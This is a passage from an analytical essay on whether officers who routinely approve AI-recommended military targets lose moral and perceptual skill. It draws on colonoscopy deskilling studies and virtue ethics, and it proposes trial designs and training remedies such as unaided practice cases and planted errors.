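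More worryingly, the flat result could mean that the software slowed these doctors' learning. On average, they reached the last phase about 17 months after the first, and doctors early in their careers might be expected to improve over that time. But they may also have had little left to learn. Pedersen and colleagues cite earlier research in which trainees' detection rates stopped rising after an initial 300 colonoscopies. The study cannot settle the question because it had no group of similar doctors who worked without the software throughout.

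Trials with trainees usually measure how AI software affects their performance while they use it. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a meta-analysis of randomised trials up to May 2026, compares their detection rates with and without the software. A large benefit in such trials is good for patients, but it could occur whether trainees learn a great deal from the software or nothing.

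### Whether aids can teach

Oettl and colleagues are optimistic about doctors who have already qualified. They argue that having to review each suggestion and confirm or override it reinforces a doctor's reasoning, and that doctors freed from routine work will develop higher skills, as mathematicians did with calculators. Their main example is a study of radiology residents scoring lung disease on chest X-rays. Those who used an AI tool made significantly fewer errors, agreed with one another 22 percent more, and stayed alert to the tool's mistakes.

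Oettl and colleagues call this upskilling, but they do not report testing the residents without the tool. Agreement is especially weak evidence of skill, since people who all follow the same software will agree even when the software is wrong. Hallam's cell could become more consistent in the same way without any officer getting better at reading footage.

They also claim that deskilling becomes a legitimate concern only when a machine does a whole task by itself. The Polish study, which they cite elsewhere in the article, is evidence against this. If its result is real, doctors' unaided performance fell after they had worked for a few months with an assistant that left every decision to them.

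The stronger doctors in Japan improved in rooms without the software, which is the best evidence that an aid can teach. They may have learned from its marks what they had been overlooking. The weaker doctors, who had more to learn, showed no such gain. If the same is true of targeting, software that flags signs of civilians might help officers who already look for those signs get better at spotting them, and do little for officers who don't. But the Japanese hospital had no group of doctors who never used the software, so its stronger doctors might have improved just as much without it.

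### When an intact skill no longer fits the work

A doctor can also become less competent without losing any skill. In *Ontological deskilling*, a philosophical article about medicine, Germenis (2026) argues that doctors learn to understand patients using established disease categories, and that software is now sorting patients into new groups by molecular data and predicted risk. A doctor may recognise the old diseases as well as ever and still be unable to judge whether a patient belongs in one of the new groups, or what belonging to it would mean.

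Hovd's point that skills depend on their surroundings applies here too. If Hallam's software picks targets mainly from phone records, she could pass a test on raw footage and still judge the software's recommendations poorly. Germenis offers no data on how often this happens to doctors, but he gives a reason not to rely on unaided tests alone.

### How strong the clinical evidence is

Sánchez, who last searched the literature in August 2026, found only one study with direct evidence on unaided skill after exposure to AI, the Polish one, and rates it as an early signal. The review leaves out the Japanese and Norwegian results, so it understates how much research had been published by then. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, another 2026 review, more accurately describes the evidence on deskilling as inconsistent.

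None of the three colonoscopy studies randomly assigned doctors to work with or without the software. A convincing trial would do this, have them work that way for many months, then test both groups without the software, once immediately and again after a break. If the software group did worse only on the first test, they would have picked up a habit, but if they did worse on both, they would probably have lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works with and without the software in random order.

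Until someone runs such a trial, the evidence for skill decay among doctors is weak. The decline in the Polish study was probably not due to chance alone, but a change in patients could explain much of it, and neither later study reproduced it. There is considerably stronger evidence that wrong or missing prompts mislead doctors while they are using the software, although it comes mostly from small experiments with an unrealistic number of errors.

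The studies that found no decline are only partly reassuring for an army. The Japanese doctors kept working without the software in half of the rooms, and the experienced Norwegian doctors had used it for only a few months. No doctor in these studies used software for every patient over many years, as Hallam does for her targets.

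## Whether moral judgment decays as technical skill does

Casner's pilots lost their place on the chart and Budzyń's doctors found fewer growths in the bowel, but both groups were doing technical work. Vallor's argument is about the ability to see that a strike would be wrong, so these findings support it only if moral judgment fades as technical skills do. Several philosophers hold that virtue is a kind of skill, or very like one. But they mostly discuss how people learn it, and people can forget two things at very different rates even if they learned them in the same way.

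### Virtue as a skill

The philosopher Julia Annas (2023) defines a virtue as a lasting disposition to act reliably in certain ways, such as bravely or generously. People acquire a virtue by learning to think, decide, act and feel in those ways, and she thinks nobody can understand virtue without understanding this learning. In another essay, Annas (2023) compares it to learning a practical skill.

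Annas thinks virtue takes more than repetition. A review of her book *Intelligent Virtue* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews picks out two features that she thinks virtues share with expert skills, "the need to learn" and "the drive to aspire". A learner has to understand why her teacher acts as he does to decide correctly in situations he never showed her, and she has to want to improve. Adams (2015), in *Comments on Intelligent Virtue*, credits Annas with explaining how a virtuous act can be quick without being mindless. The person's intelligence guides the act, even though she does not think through every step again.

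On Annas's account, Major Hallam gets no practice from approving forty targets without opening a file, so the approvals don't make her wiser, but it doesn't follow that they reduce the wisdom she already had.

In *The Skillfulness of Virtue*, Matt Stichter (2018) goes further than Annas by treating virtue as a skill rather than something like one. He bases his account on psychological research into expertise and self-regulation, which is how people direct their own conduct towards a goal. Elsewhere he describes a virtuous person as an expert in several moral skills.

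If virtue is a skill, as Stichter holds, findings about skill decay should apply to it unless someone can give a reason for an exception. Arthur's review found that people lose cognitive skills faster than physical ones, and moral judgment, if it is a skill, is a cognitive one. Annas holds that virtue only resembles skill, in which case the resemblance might extend to how virtue is learned but not to how it decays.

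Aristotle gives one reason to doubt the stronger view. He observes that someone who makes a mistake on purpose is a better craftsman than someone who makes it unwillingly, but that in practical wisdom the deliberate mistake is worse. A violinist who plays a wrong note to show a pupil what it sounds like is still a good violinist, but an officer who knowingly approves an unjust strike has shown that she lacks practical wisdom.

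Vallor can accept this, because she distinguishes moral skill from virtue. Her argument requires only that the skill can fade.

### Noticing what matters

Moral perception is the skill most likely to suffer in a targeting cell. *Virtue and Reason* (McDowell, 1979) gives the best-known modern account of it, describing virtue as a trained sensitivity to what particular situations require. A kind person reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness, which McDowell calls a sort of perceptual capacity. She must also notice when something else matters more. An act may upset one person and still be right because another is entitled to it. Someone who saw only the hurt feelings would do the wrong thing, so real kindness includes the sensitivity people associate with fairness. McDowell concludes that the virtues are aspects of one complex sensitivity.

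McDowell denies that anybody could write this sensitivity down as rules. However careful the code, cases would arise in which applying it mechanically would seem wrong to someone who has it. He uses an example from Wittgenstein to answer the objection that judgment without rules cannot be rational. A pupil told to keep adding 2 does so correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004 and 1,008 and insists that he is doing the same thing as before. McDowell takes the example to show that even in arithmetic, people agree on how to continue partly because they share a sense of what counts as going on in the same way. He thinks moral judgment depends on a similar shared sense and is no less rational for it.

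Pupils acquire moral sensitivity when a teacher shows them what to do in a few cases and talks about why. They can then handle new cases. When several facts about a situation could move a person to act, the one that stands out to her reflects her character.

This explains why targeting software could affect moral skill even if it makes no moral decisions. The footage of a house shows a parked van, a man who resembles a suspect, and children's clothes on a washing line. A recommendation draws Hallam's attention to the man before she has looked at anything else. If McDowell is right, deciding what to focus on is a large part of moral judgment, and the software has done that part for her.

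McDowell does not discuss what happens to the sensitivity when people stop using it. He says that instruction can alter and enrich it, so perhaps neglect can impoverish it. But trained sensitivities vary greatly in how long they last. An adult who reads nothing for a year can still read afterward, whereas Casner's pilots had trouble with a kind of navigation they had once known well. McDowell's account therefore helps identify what Hallam might lose, but it does not make the loss more certain.

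His view also makes lost skill harder to diagnose. Suppose two officers see the clothes, and one approves the strike anyway to please her commander. McDowell, following Aristotle, holds that she did not fully share the other officer's view of the house, because her desire to please clouded her appreciation of what she saw. In McDowell's terms, the danger to the children would "silence" the commander's displeasure for a virtuous officer, so that it would be no reason at all rather than an outweighed one.

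This only partly fits the rule of proportionality, which requires officers to weigh civilian deaths against military advantage. Hallam can still weigh the advantage of killing a militant while giving no weight to a quota. If pressure to meet a quota can impair an officer's perception, she may overlook the clothes even though she gets plenty of practice. A tester who assumed she lacked practice would then propose the wrong remedy.

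### Whether people forget practical wisdom

In Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle separates practical wisdom from science and craft. He argues that it cannot be only a reasoned state, because people can forget a state of that kind but do not forget practical wisdom. The idea is plausible, though he gives no example. A man can forget geometry, but if he said he had forgotten why killing children was wrong, we would suspect that he had stopped caring.

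In Book I of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that virtuous activities are more durable even than knowledge of the sciences. Happy people, he says, spend their lives most readily and most continuously in the best of these activities, and "this seems to be the reason why we do not forget them."

Aristotle's claim that people retain virtue is much more comforting for an army than his reason, which is that they never stop exercising it. If that is the reason, an officer whose work no longer calls for judgment has lost some of what protected her. A defender of Aristotle could answer that life always calls for some virtue. Hallam still disciplines subordinates, keeps or breaks promises and looks after her parents, so she has no idle years in which to forget. But then her judgment about targets survives only if those other activities maintain it.

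Practical wisdom also depends on knowing particulars, and Aristotle does not guarantee that people will remember them. In his example, a man who knows that light meats are wholesome but not which meats are light will be worse at producing health than a man who knows only that chicken is wholesome. Hallam may keep her conviction that a strike must not kill a family for a small advantage, but forget what a family home looks like through an infrared camera at night. She would then approve strikes that she would condemn if she knew who was inside. Aristotle says that errors in deliberation can concern either the universal or the particular, and the evidence from clinics bears mainly on errors about particulars.

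Aristotle also thinks practical wisdom can be destroyed. He says that pleasure and pain can ruin a person's judgment about what to do, so that she no longer sees what she ought to be acting for, and that temperance preserves this judgment. Pleasure doesn't affect her judgment that a triangle has certain angles. An officer might come to enjoy an easy shift, or to dread the questions that follow a refusal. Over several years this could damage her judgment more than lack of practice would, and it resembles the habit of deference that worries Ringquist and Thompson.

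None of this helps Lieutenant Marsh, who never acquired practical wisdom about targets. Even if Aristotle is right about forgetting, the cell could be left with nobody who has that wisdom once the veterans retire.

The claim may not deserve much weight, even for Hallam. Aristotle had no measurements to support it, and a follower could explain away any evidence against it. If Hallam judged badly after ten years of approvals, the follower could say that she had never possessed practical wisdom. That answer would not help an army find out whether its veterans can still judge a file.

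### Learning without feedback

Hallam can lose only what she has learned, and experience produces real expertise only under certain conditions. The psychologist Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting mistaken intuitions, while Klein, also a psychologist, had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they agreed that people develop reliable intuition only in an environment with valid cues, meaning observable signs with a stable connection to what happens next. People also need prolonged practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, also say that expertise requires immediate, accurate feedback and a predictable task.

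Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet these conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. The test soon showed them whether they were right.

Kahneman's early work did not meet these conditions. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training and felt confident that he could predict how each would perform in combat. Reports from the officer school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value. He still felt just as strongly that he understood each new candidate, and he named this the illusion of validity. An officer's confidence is therefore poor evidence that she can judge well, whether or not she has software.

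Kahneman and Klein describe warfare, like poker, as an environment with valid cues and a great deal of uncertainty, where good choices improve the odds but don't guarantee the result. So the cues Hallam needs probably exist, but her difficulty is getting feedback. A poker player sees the cards within minutes, whereas after a strike on a house, nobody may ever find out who lived there.

Some feedback could even teach her the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who was often right about which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He confirmed his intuitions by feeling the patients' tongues, but he did not wash his hands between patients, so he was infecting them. If an army recorded the men it killed as militants because it had targeted them as militants, Hallam's record would look as accurate as the physician's.

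Officers who get poor feedback may have little skill to lose, but poor feedback also weakens the case for replacing them with software. Kahneman and Klein cite a meta-analysis of 136 studies. Statistical formulas predicted better than professionals in 63 of them, about equally well in 65 and worse in 8. But Kahneman and Klein add that a formula needs a reliable, measurable outcome and a body of similar cases. If nobody finds out who was in a house that was struck, the engineers who build the software lack that outcome too.

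People may also be good at one part of a job and bad at another. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and consider it the norm. They cite a 1992 review in which the psychologist James Shanteau found expertise among photo interpreters but poor performance among intelligence analysts and court judges. Hallam's job resembles all three. She may be expert at spotting a washing line but much less skilled at inferring a man's allegiance from his phone calls or deciding whether two deaths are too many. If so, she has most reason to protect her perceptual skill, which is also the easiest to test.

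A defender of Vallor could object that these are conditions for good predictions, and that deciding whether two deaths are too many is not a prediction. No later event will show Hallam that she was wrong about that, even if she learns every fact about the strike. McDowell's pupils learn from a teacher who says "Don't you see?" and then describes the case differently until they do. Hallam could have learned this way from a colleague who argued with her over a file, without anyone needing to visit the house.

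If this is how officers learn, an army should worry less about how many cases they judge than about whether they still discuss those cases. A cell of 20 people that makes hundreds of decisions an hour has little time to do so. But without facts to correct them, colleagues who share a mistaken view of a district will also confirm it to one another when they talk.

### Moral practice outside targeting

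Whether an officer's other duties maintain her judgment about targets depends on how far moral skill transfers from those duties to targeting. Writers on expertise and virtue give reasons both for and against such transfer.

McDowell's view suggests that moral judgment transfers between tasks. If virtue is a single sensitivity, an officer uses the same capacity to notice that a subordinate is too frightened to speak as she does to notice the clothes in aerial footage. Fractionated expertise suggests the opposite. Kahneman and Klein mention weather forecasters who predict rain well but hail less well, and auditors who can assess a firm's accounts receivable but are much worse at spotting signs of fraud. The two tasks in each example have far more in common than managing soldiers and reading aerial footage do.

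*How Did She Get So Good?*, a critical discussion of Stichter's book, argues from cases of transferable skill in moral and non-moral life that Stichter may over-intellectualise virtue. If people carry moral skill from one part of life to another without consciously setting themselves a standard, Hallam's life outside the cell could preserve more of her judgment than a theory based on deliberate practice implies.

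Both sides may be right about different parts of the skill. Hallam's concern for children probably survives in any life that includes other people. But her ability to recognize signs of children in grainy footage may fade, because she doesn't use it at home. Researchers could test the two separately by giving her some cases in writing that mention the children, and others as raw footage in which she has to find signs of them herself. If years of approvals had made her worse only on the footage, her moral perception would have declined while her values survived.

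### Whether stable character explains conduct

The arguments from virtue assume that people have fairly stable characters that show in what they do. Gilbert Harman, in *Moral Philosophy Meets Social Psychology* (1999), and John Doris, in *Lack of Character* (2002), doubted this. Their position, called situationism, is that small features of a situation explain conduct much better than broad traits such as honesty or compassion.

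A 1973 experiment by the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson is directly relevant to a hurried targeting cell. They sent 40 theology students, one at a time, to give a talk in another building. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Of those with time to spare, 63 percent offered help, compared with 45 percent of those in a moderate hurry and 10 percent of those who believed they were late. Some students were going to talk about the parable of the Good Samaritan, but the topic made no significant difference to whether they helped.

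Darley and Batson reported that some of the students, because they were hurried, did not perceive the scene as one that called for a moral decision, so they never decided to ignore the man. If haste can impair a theology student's moral perception in a few minutes, it can impair Hallam's on her first day with the software, and giving her more time might restore it at once.

Virtue ethicists usually reply that the experiments show what most people do, and that virtue was never common. Annas describes virtue as the result of a long education, which most people in a psychology experiment have presumably not completed. This reply protects the theory but somewhat weakens Vallor's argument. If very few people are virtuous, very few officers are, and an army has less virtue to lose than she supposes.

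Another reply is that the same virtue can produce different behaviour in different situations. The hurried students had promised to be somewhere, and someone was waiting for them. Adams's point that present intelligence guides virtue implies that a compassionate person will sometimes walk past, so counting who stopped is a crude measure of compassion. But a man groaning in a doorway had a strong claim on their time. Nine in ten of the most hurried students walked past him, and it is hard to believe that they had weighed that claim properly.

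Stichter answers the situationist critique more directly, devoting a chapter to it. He accepts that psychological experiments show many obstacles to acting well, even for people with the best intentions. This suits a theory of virtue as skill, because situations affect skilled people too. A pianist plays worse with cold hands but still has her skill, part of which is knowing to warm them first. Similarly, an officer's moral skill could include noticing that she is rushed and asking for another ten minutes, although she would need the authority to take them.

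Doris allows that people have narrow traits which are stable in a particular kind of situation. A trained ability to spot signs of civilians in drone footage would be one. Situationism is therefore compatible with the loss of that ability, even if it refutes broader claims about military virtue. It also undermines the hope that practice in other situations will help preserve it. If traits are as narrow as Doris thinks, we can infer little from Hallam's patience with her subordinates about how she will treat a stranger's house on a screen.

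### Machine advice on moral questions

Researchers have begun to test how machine advice affects moral judgment, mostly with civilians and in a single session. In an early example, *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) noticed that ChatGPT gave conflicting advice on whether it is right to sacrifice one life to save five. They then gave 767 Americans one of two versions of the trolley problem. In one version, a person can save five people from a runaway trolley by diverting it onto one person; in the other, by pushing a man in front of it. Each participant first read advice from ChatGPT for or against the sacrifice.

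Participants tended to agree with whichever advice they had read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. About 80 percent said they would have given the same answer without the advice, but the two groups' answers differed too much for all of them to be right. This is a reason for caution about self-reports such as those in *Robots in the moral loop*.

The advice changed participants' judgments about a case they had just encountered. Krügel and colleagues did not measure how well participants judged beforehand or test them later without advice, so the experiment shows immediate influence but provides no evidence about lasting loss of moral judgment. Trolley problems also state every relevant fact in advance, so they do not test moral perception, which may be the first skill to decline in a targeting cell.

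*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025) has the same limitation. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues paid people according to the die rolls they reported. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but fewer than one in five were honest when they could instead set a machine a general goal, such as maximising profit. People may find it easier to cheat when they can leave the details to a machine and never have to state the lie. The results are a serious warning about delegation, but they do not show that people who cheat through a machine have lost the ability to recognise cheating.

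*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), comes a little closer to officers' everyday judgment because participants discussed interpersonal conflicts. Those who talked to a chatbot that took their side became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Cheng and colleagues measured this soon after the conversation. Having such conversations every day for years might make people worse at seeing another person's side, but one exchange is not enough evidence to conclude that.

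No published study appears to have measured officers' moral skill before and after long use of decision-support software. The 2026 scoping review of digital technology and cognition found mostly conceptual work on moral deskilling and gives no reason to think such a study exists for other professions. The claim that habitual approval weakens moral judgment is so far based on philosophical argument and on an analogy with technical skills, whose decay under automation is only partly established.

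### A study that would test for decay

Researchers could test the claim with a kind of trial that the colonoscopy research still lacks. They would first give veterans like Hallam and newcomers like Marsh an unaided test on old footage and intelligence files. They would then randomly assign officers within each group to work with or without the software for at least a year. After taking the software away, they would test everyone on new files, immediately and again after a break.

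No army should randomize how carefully it checks real strikes, so the year's work would have to consist of exercises and archived cases. Officers with software would also get through more files than the others, so the researchers would have to choose between giving both groups the same number of cases and giving them the same number of hours. An army would probably learn more from equal hours, because that is how it would use the software.

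The main score would be the share of morally relevant cues that officers notice, such as children's clothes, an ambulance or people queuing for bread. A panel would agree on the cues in advance. The test should ask an open question, such as what the officer would want to settle before a strike, because asking whether she can see any signs of children would tell her what to look for.

An officer who flags everything will notice every cue, so the researchers must also count false alarms. Suppose that Hallam flags 70 percent of real cues and 10 percent of innocent details before the year, and 50 and 3 percent after it. A standard measure of the ability to tell signal from noise subtracts the normal score of the false-alarm rate from that of the detection rate, which gives 0.52 + 1.28 = 1.8 before and 0.00 + 1.88 = 1.9 after. Hallam notices fewer cues because she has become more reluctant to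 raise a doubt, not because she has become worse at telling cues from innocent details. Her reluctance could be just as dangerous to the people in the house as a loss of skill, but more practice at spotting cues would not cure it.

The Polish colonoscopy study gives a rough idea of how large a decline to look for. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 percent at the usual level of significance, the number of independent judgments needed in each group is

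*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.284 × 0.716 + 0.224 × 0.776) ÷ (0.284 − 0.224)² ≈ 820.

If the true fall were only three percentage points, the number would be about 3,400. If the share of cues officers noticed fell from 70 to 64 percent, it would be about 960.

These figures apply only if every judgment comes from a different officer. In practice each officer would judge many files, and her judgments would resemble one another because some officers are more observant than others. The researchers would have to multiply *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of files per officer and *ρ* is the correlation between two judgments by the same officer. The table shows the result for 40 files per officer.

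| Correlation *ρ* | Judgments per group | Officers per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 820 | 21 |
| 0.02 | 1,460 | 37 |
| 0.05 | 2,430 | 61 |
| 0.10 | 4,030 | 101 |

Giving each officer more files helps less and less. With a correlation of 0.05, the study would need at least 41 officers per group however many files each of them judged. Comparing officers with their own first test would help more. If first and last scores correlated at 0.6, the required number would fall by about a third, from 61 to 39. The study would need groups of this size for both veterans and newcomers, because it would test for a decline in veterans and a failure to improve in newcomers.

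Some moral questions, such as whether a given number of deaths is excessive, have no known correct answer against which to score officers. Researchers could still test whether officers' verdicts depend on morally relevant facts. They could show an officer, weeks apart, two versions of a case that differ only in the order of the documents, and two others that differ only in whether a family is at home. An officer whose verdict changes with the order of the documents but not with the family's presence is judging badly, whatever the correct verdict is.

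## Whether training can replace the practice that approval displaces

An army could give its officers more practice without waiting for the result of such a trial. But people who fear moral deskilling disagree about whether training can replace the practice of making real decisions.

Vallor doubts that training can replace the practice that approval displaces. She argues that armies could not make up for their troops' lost moral skill by cultivating it in the engineers who program the machines, because the engineers would have no way to acquire it. In her view, ethics textbooks and legal briefs describe an activity that people learn only by doing it repeatedly. Aristotle made a similar complaint about people who discuss virtue instead of practising it, comparing them to patients who listen carefully to the doctor but follow none of his orders. Vallor thinks it highly questionable whether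 war games and virtual-reality simulators would do better, because they may lack the "situational richness and moral gravity" that forms real virtue.

Ringquist and Thompson share much of her diagnosis but expect more from military education. They want officers' courses on using AI to include training against over-reliance, and they want staff to learn planning and intelligence preparation both with and without AI. Officers will sometimes have to plan without access to the software. An enemy can also probe a system's limits but cannot determine those of each soldier. Ringquist and Thompson compare AI to a multiplier that makes a good officer more effective and a bad one more harmful.

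They also think that AI literacy, which includes knowing when to rely on human judgment instead, can support virtue. Warnings alone may achieve little. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist quoted in Lenharo's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026), hopes that awareness of deskilling will make people reflect on which skills they want to keep. But Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) describes Wharton research in which people relied on a language model's judgment even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". The Australian cadets in Dobos's experiment may have made the opposite mistake, ignoring the labels altogether after hearing that some were wrong.

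Vallor's doubt about the richness of training matters less in a targeting cell than in an infantry platoon. Major Hallam already works at a screen, and an archived file can show her the same footage that the officer on duty saw. The gravity of a live decision is harder to reproduce, because she knows that nobody will die if she gets an archived case wrong. That probably has little effect on whether she spots children's clothes on a washing line, but it may greatly affect whether she sticks to a refusal while a commander is waiting for targets. An instructor could play the impatient commander, though. Unlike officers handling live cases, trainers can also choose cases in which investigators later found out who was in the house.

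### Vallor's own remedies

Vallor would rather leave officers some real decisions to practise on. She thinks a complete reversal of automation might be ideal, but doubts that armies would give up something so useful. She suggests restricting automation to contexts where human judgment is consistently and gravely inadequate and leads to morally intolerable error, and leaving all other decisions to soldiers.

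Missile defence would probably pass this test. The first search of satellite imagery might too, since people can look at only a tiny part of it. Automated ranking of targets is harder to justify, because staff can rank targets themselves and armies automate the work largely for speed. To apply the test, an army would have to know how often its officers make mistakes without the software. It also needs that error rate to weigh fewer errors against lost skill.

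Vallor also proposes software to improve moral skill. It could highlight morally important features of the battlefield, or show soldiers how well their habits and patterns of decision-making fit military norms of honour, courage and restraint.

Some evidence favours aids that give hints over aids that make the decision. UA.News' *After AI help, participants skipped tasks without chatbot more often* describes three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, 354 people did 12 fraction problems, some with the help of a chatbot, and then three more after the researchers switched it off without warning. Those who had used the chatbot skipped or failed more of the last three. A second experiment with 667 people had similar results, especially when the chatbot had given answers instead of hints, and a third found the same loss of persistence in reading comprehension. But if participants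 chose what to ask for, those who asked for hints may have been more motivated to begin with. Each session also lasted only about 15 minutes, which is too short for anyone to forget how to do fractions. Grace Liu, who led the research, thinks people who get used to instant answers may come to see slower methods as inefficient.

The colonoscopy software also flags things and leaves the decision to the doctor. If it caused the fall in the Polish doctors' unaided detection rate, an aid that flags washing lines could teach Hallam to wait for the flag. It would be safer for the flag to appear after she has recorded her own verdict, so that she has to look for herself before she sees what she missed.

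Feedback on habits also comes after the decision. The software could show Hallam that she opened older photographs for only three of her last forty targets, or that she refuses fewer strikes towards the end of a shift. Scoring her restraint would be harder, because someone would have to define it as something countable, and officers might then learn to aim for a good score.

A February 2026 War on the Rocks essay on campaign planning proposes that AI should give commanders several internally consistent framings of a problem instead of a complete solution, while planners show where each one fails. In a targeting cell, the software might present one case that a house is a militant's headquarters and another that it is a family home. Hallam would have to choose between them, but the software could still leave out the most important fact.

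### Recording a verdict before seeing the recommendation

An army could also hold back the recommendation until the officer has recorded her own verdict and a reason for it. She could change her verdict after seeing the recommendation, and the log would keep both answers. This would slow skill decay in veterans and give newcomers like Lieutenant Marsh practice they would otherwise miss, though only in judging houses the software had already picked.

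It would do less to reduce automation bias, since officers might still reverse sound verdicts, as Holbrook's participants did. The army could require a written reason for each reversal, so Hallam would have to state what information the software had that she lacked. But the rules should accept "something looks wrong" as a reason for refusing. Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist interviewed by Defense One, warns that the step-by-step style of language models can discourage experienced analysts from using the intuition that catches rare exceptions.

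An American trial with 70 doctors suggests that doctors can judge a case before consulting AI and lose little of its benefit. According to *A technológia árnyoldala* (2026), an article on the Hungarian lifestyle site Life, doctors averaged 85 percent on written diagnostic cases when the AI gave the first opinion, 82 percent when they used it for a second opinion, and 75 percent with conventional resources. In a trial this small, the three-point difference between the two ways of using AI may be due to chance. The scores measure how well doctors did with help, so they do not show whether judging first preserved any skill. Written cases also leave little for doctors to notice on their own.

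Michael Gerlich, who studies the effects of AI on thinking, recommends a similar routine in The Independent Singapore's *The AI shortcut*. He advises people to work on a problem alone, ask the AI targeted questions if they get stuck, and then give it their answer and ask for feedback. He thinks this routine does not erode skill, but his advice is not based on a trial.

But Hallam then has to judge the whole case before she gets any help, which takes up much of the time the software was supposed to save. At the pace the US Army wants to reach with Maven, she would have about 72 seconds per decision, so she could not do this properly for every target.

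### Regular cases without the software

Regulators encourage airline pilots to fly by hand when conditions allow, and an army could similarly have its officers regularly decide some cases without a machine recommendation. This would mainly help officers keep skills they already have. A newcomer would also need a teacher, because practice without correction could reinforce her mistakes.

Suppose Hallam approves 50 targets a day and normally takes two minutes to review each one. For one target in ten, chosen at random so that she can't pick the easy ones, she first judges the raw file unaided, which takes ten minutes. She then sees the recommendation and does her usual review. The added time is

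50 × 0.1 × 10 = 50 minutes a day.

Her total reviewing time rises from 100 to 150 minutes, though this depends heavily on how long an unaided judgment takes. She does 110 practice cases in a month of 22 working days.

| Minutes per unaided case | Added time per day | Added time per month | Practice cases per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 minutes | 5.5 hours | 110 |
| 10 | 50 minutes | 18.3 hours | 110 |
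| 20 | 100 minutes | 36.7 hours | 110 |

If officers' eight-hour shifts are already full and each practice case takes ten minutes, a cell of 20 would need about two more people to maintain its output. But at the pace the US Army wants from Maven, 20 people would make 1,000 decisions an hour, or 50 each. Judging one in ten of those unaided would add 50 minutes to every hour's work and cut output to about 545 decisions an hour. An army working at that pace would therefore do better to fix the number of practice cases than the proportion, since five a day take 50 minutes whether Hallam approves 50 targets or 400.

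These cases could also be used to monitor her. If each of the 110 monthly cases contained one cue that a panel had agreed on, and she noticed 70 percent of the cues, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points for a month and 2.5 for a year. A serious decline would probably show in the yearly figures, though no single month's figures could establish it.

It is uncertain whether 110 cases a month would preserve her judgment. The German studies of airline pilots suggest that a modest amount of recent practice can help. But regular days without the software may not have protected the Polish doctors, and if they had fallen into a habit of waiting for prompts, more such days might not have broken it.

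The software has already picked out these houses, so Hallam practises judging them but not searching for them. Some of her cases should therefore start with unmarked footage. An hour of this a week would add about four hours a month.

### Rotation through posts with full decisions

An army could periodically post officers to units that build targets from raw intelligence. If each officer spent six months of every three years there, a sixth of them would be away at any moment, and the army would need 24 officers to fill 20 seats. Returning officers would also need some time to relearn the district.

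Months away from the software would give a veteran more continuous practice than a few files a day, and might also break a habit of deference. That may be why the Norwegian doctors, tested after they had stopped using their software, showed no clear decline. Rotation alone would not protect an officer from automation bias once she returned to the cell.

The order of Marsh's postings matters most. If she judged raw files for two years before she saw a recommendation, she would have a skill to maintain. A study of high-school students described by The Independent Singapore gives this some support. Students who solved mathematics problems with AI tools did better while they had the tools, but once they lost them, they did worse than students who had never used them. The retired Australian general Mick Ryan expects armies to commission more officers whose critical thinking is less developed because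 they relied on generative AI at university. If he is right, Marsh's successors will need a longer apprenticeship than Hallam did.

Rotation depends on the army keeping posts in which people still make the whole decision. Each unit that adopts targeting software may eliminate such a post, so rotation would work best alongside Vallor's proposal to restrict automation.

### Planted wrong recommendations

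Trainers could put false recommendations into an officer's queue, record whether she approved them, and tell her afterwards. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into the X-rays of passengers' luggage. In a targeting cell, trainers would have to make sure that no planted target could be sent to an aircraft, and the safest way would be to use queues made up entirely of archived cases.

Planting errors among the recommendations addresses automation bias and fading vigilance. If Hallam reviews 50 recommendations a day and one in 200 is wrong, one planted error a day would mean she sees five times as many errors. She would have more reason to open the file, and each planted error would have a known answer.

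The measure works only if Marsh learns that answer. Holbrook's participants received plenty of wrong advice but never found out which advice was wrong, so they had little reason to stop following it. In another experiment summarised by Life, misleading AI explanations made 111 novice medical students less accurate, and their confidence did not reliably indicate whether they were right. Marsh could likewise approve a planted error and feel sure she was right.

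Planted errors could also make officers too suspicious. A War on the Rocks article on generative AI calls for training against trusting these systems either too much or too little, and says their reliability varies enormously by task. Trainers should therefore include correct but surprising recommendations, such as an accurate warning that a man who seems to hold a rifle is carrying a camera, and count how often officers wrongly reject them.

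One planted case would take seven minutes of Hallam's day, two for the review and five for the explanation. Writing a convincing case would take trainers longer, and they can plant only mistakes they have thought of. The same War on the Rocks article points out that generative models change constantly, so last year's planted errors might prepare officers for mistakes the software no longer makes.

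### Review of past strikes

Officers learn more from all this practice if they find out whether they were right. An army could investigate a sample of past strikes, using later imagery, hospital records and witnesses, and then return each strike's file to the officer who approved it. She should review the file before learning the outcome, because a mistake can seem obvious in hindsight.

Poor feedback holds back both veterans and newcomers. Reviews address this problem, but a review that arrives months later is much slower than the rapid feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary.

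The sample should be random. If an army examined only the strikes that caused a scandal, its officers would learn about those and not about their usual mistakes. The sample should also include some refusals, which the army could check, perhaps by keeping a drone over the house for a day to see who lives there. Otherwise Hallam would hear about civilians she killed but never about militants she wrongly spared, and could become too reluctant to approve strikes.

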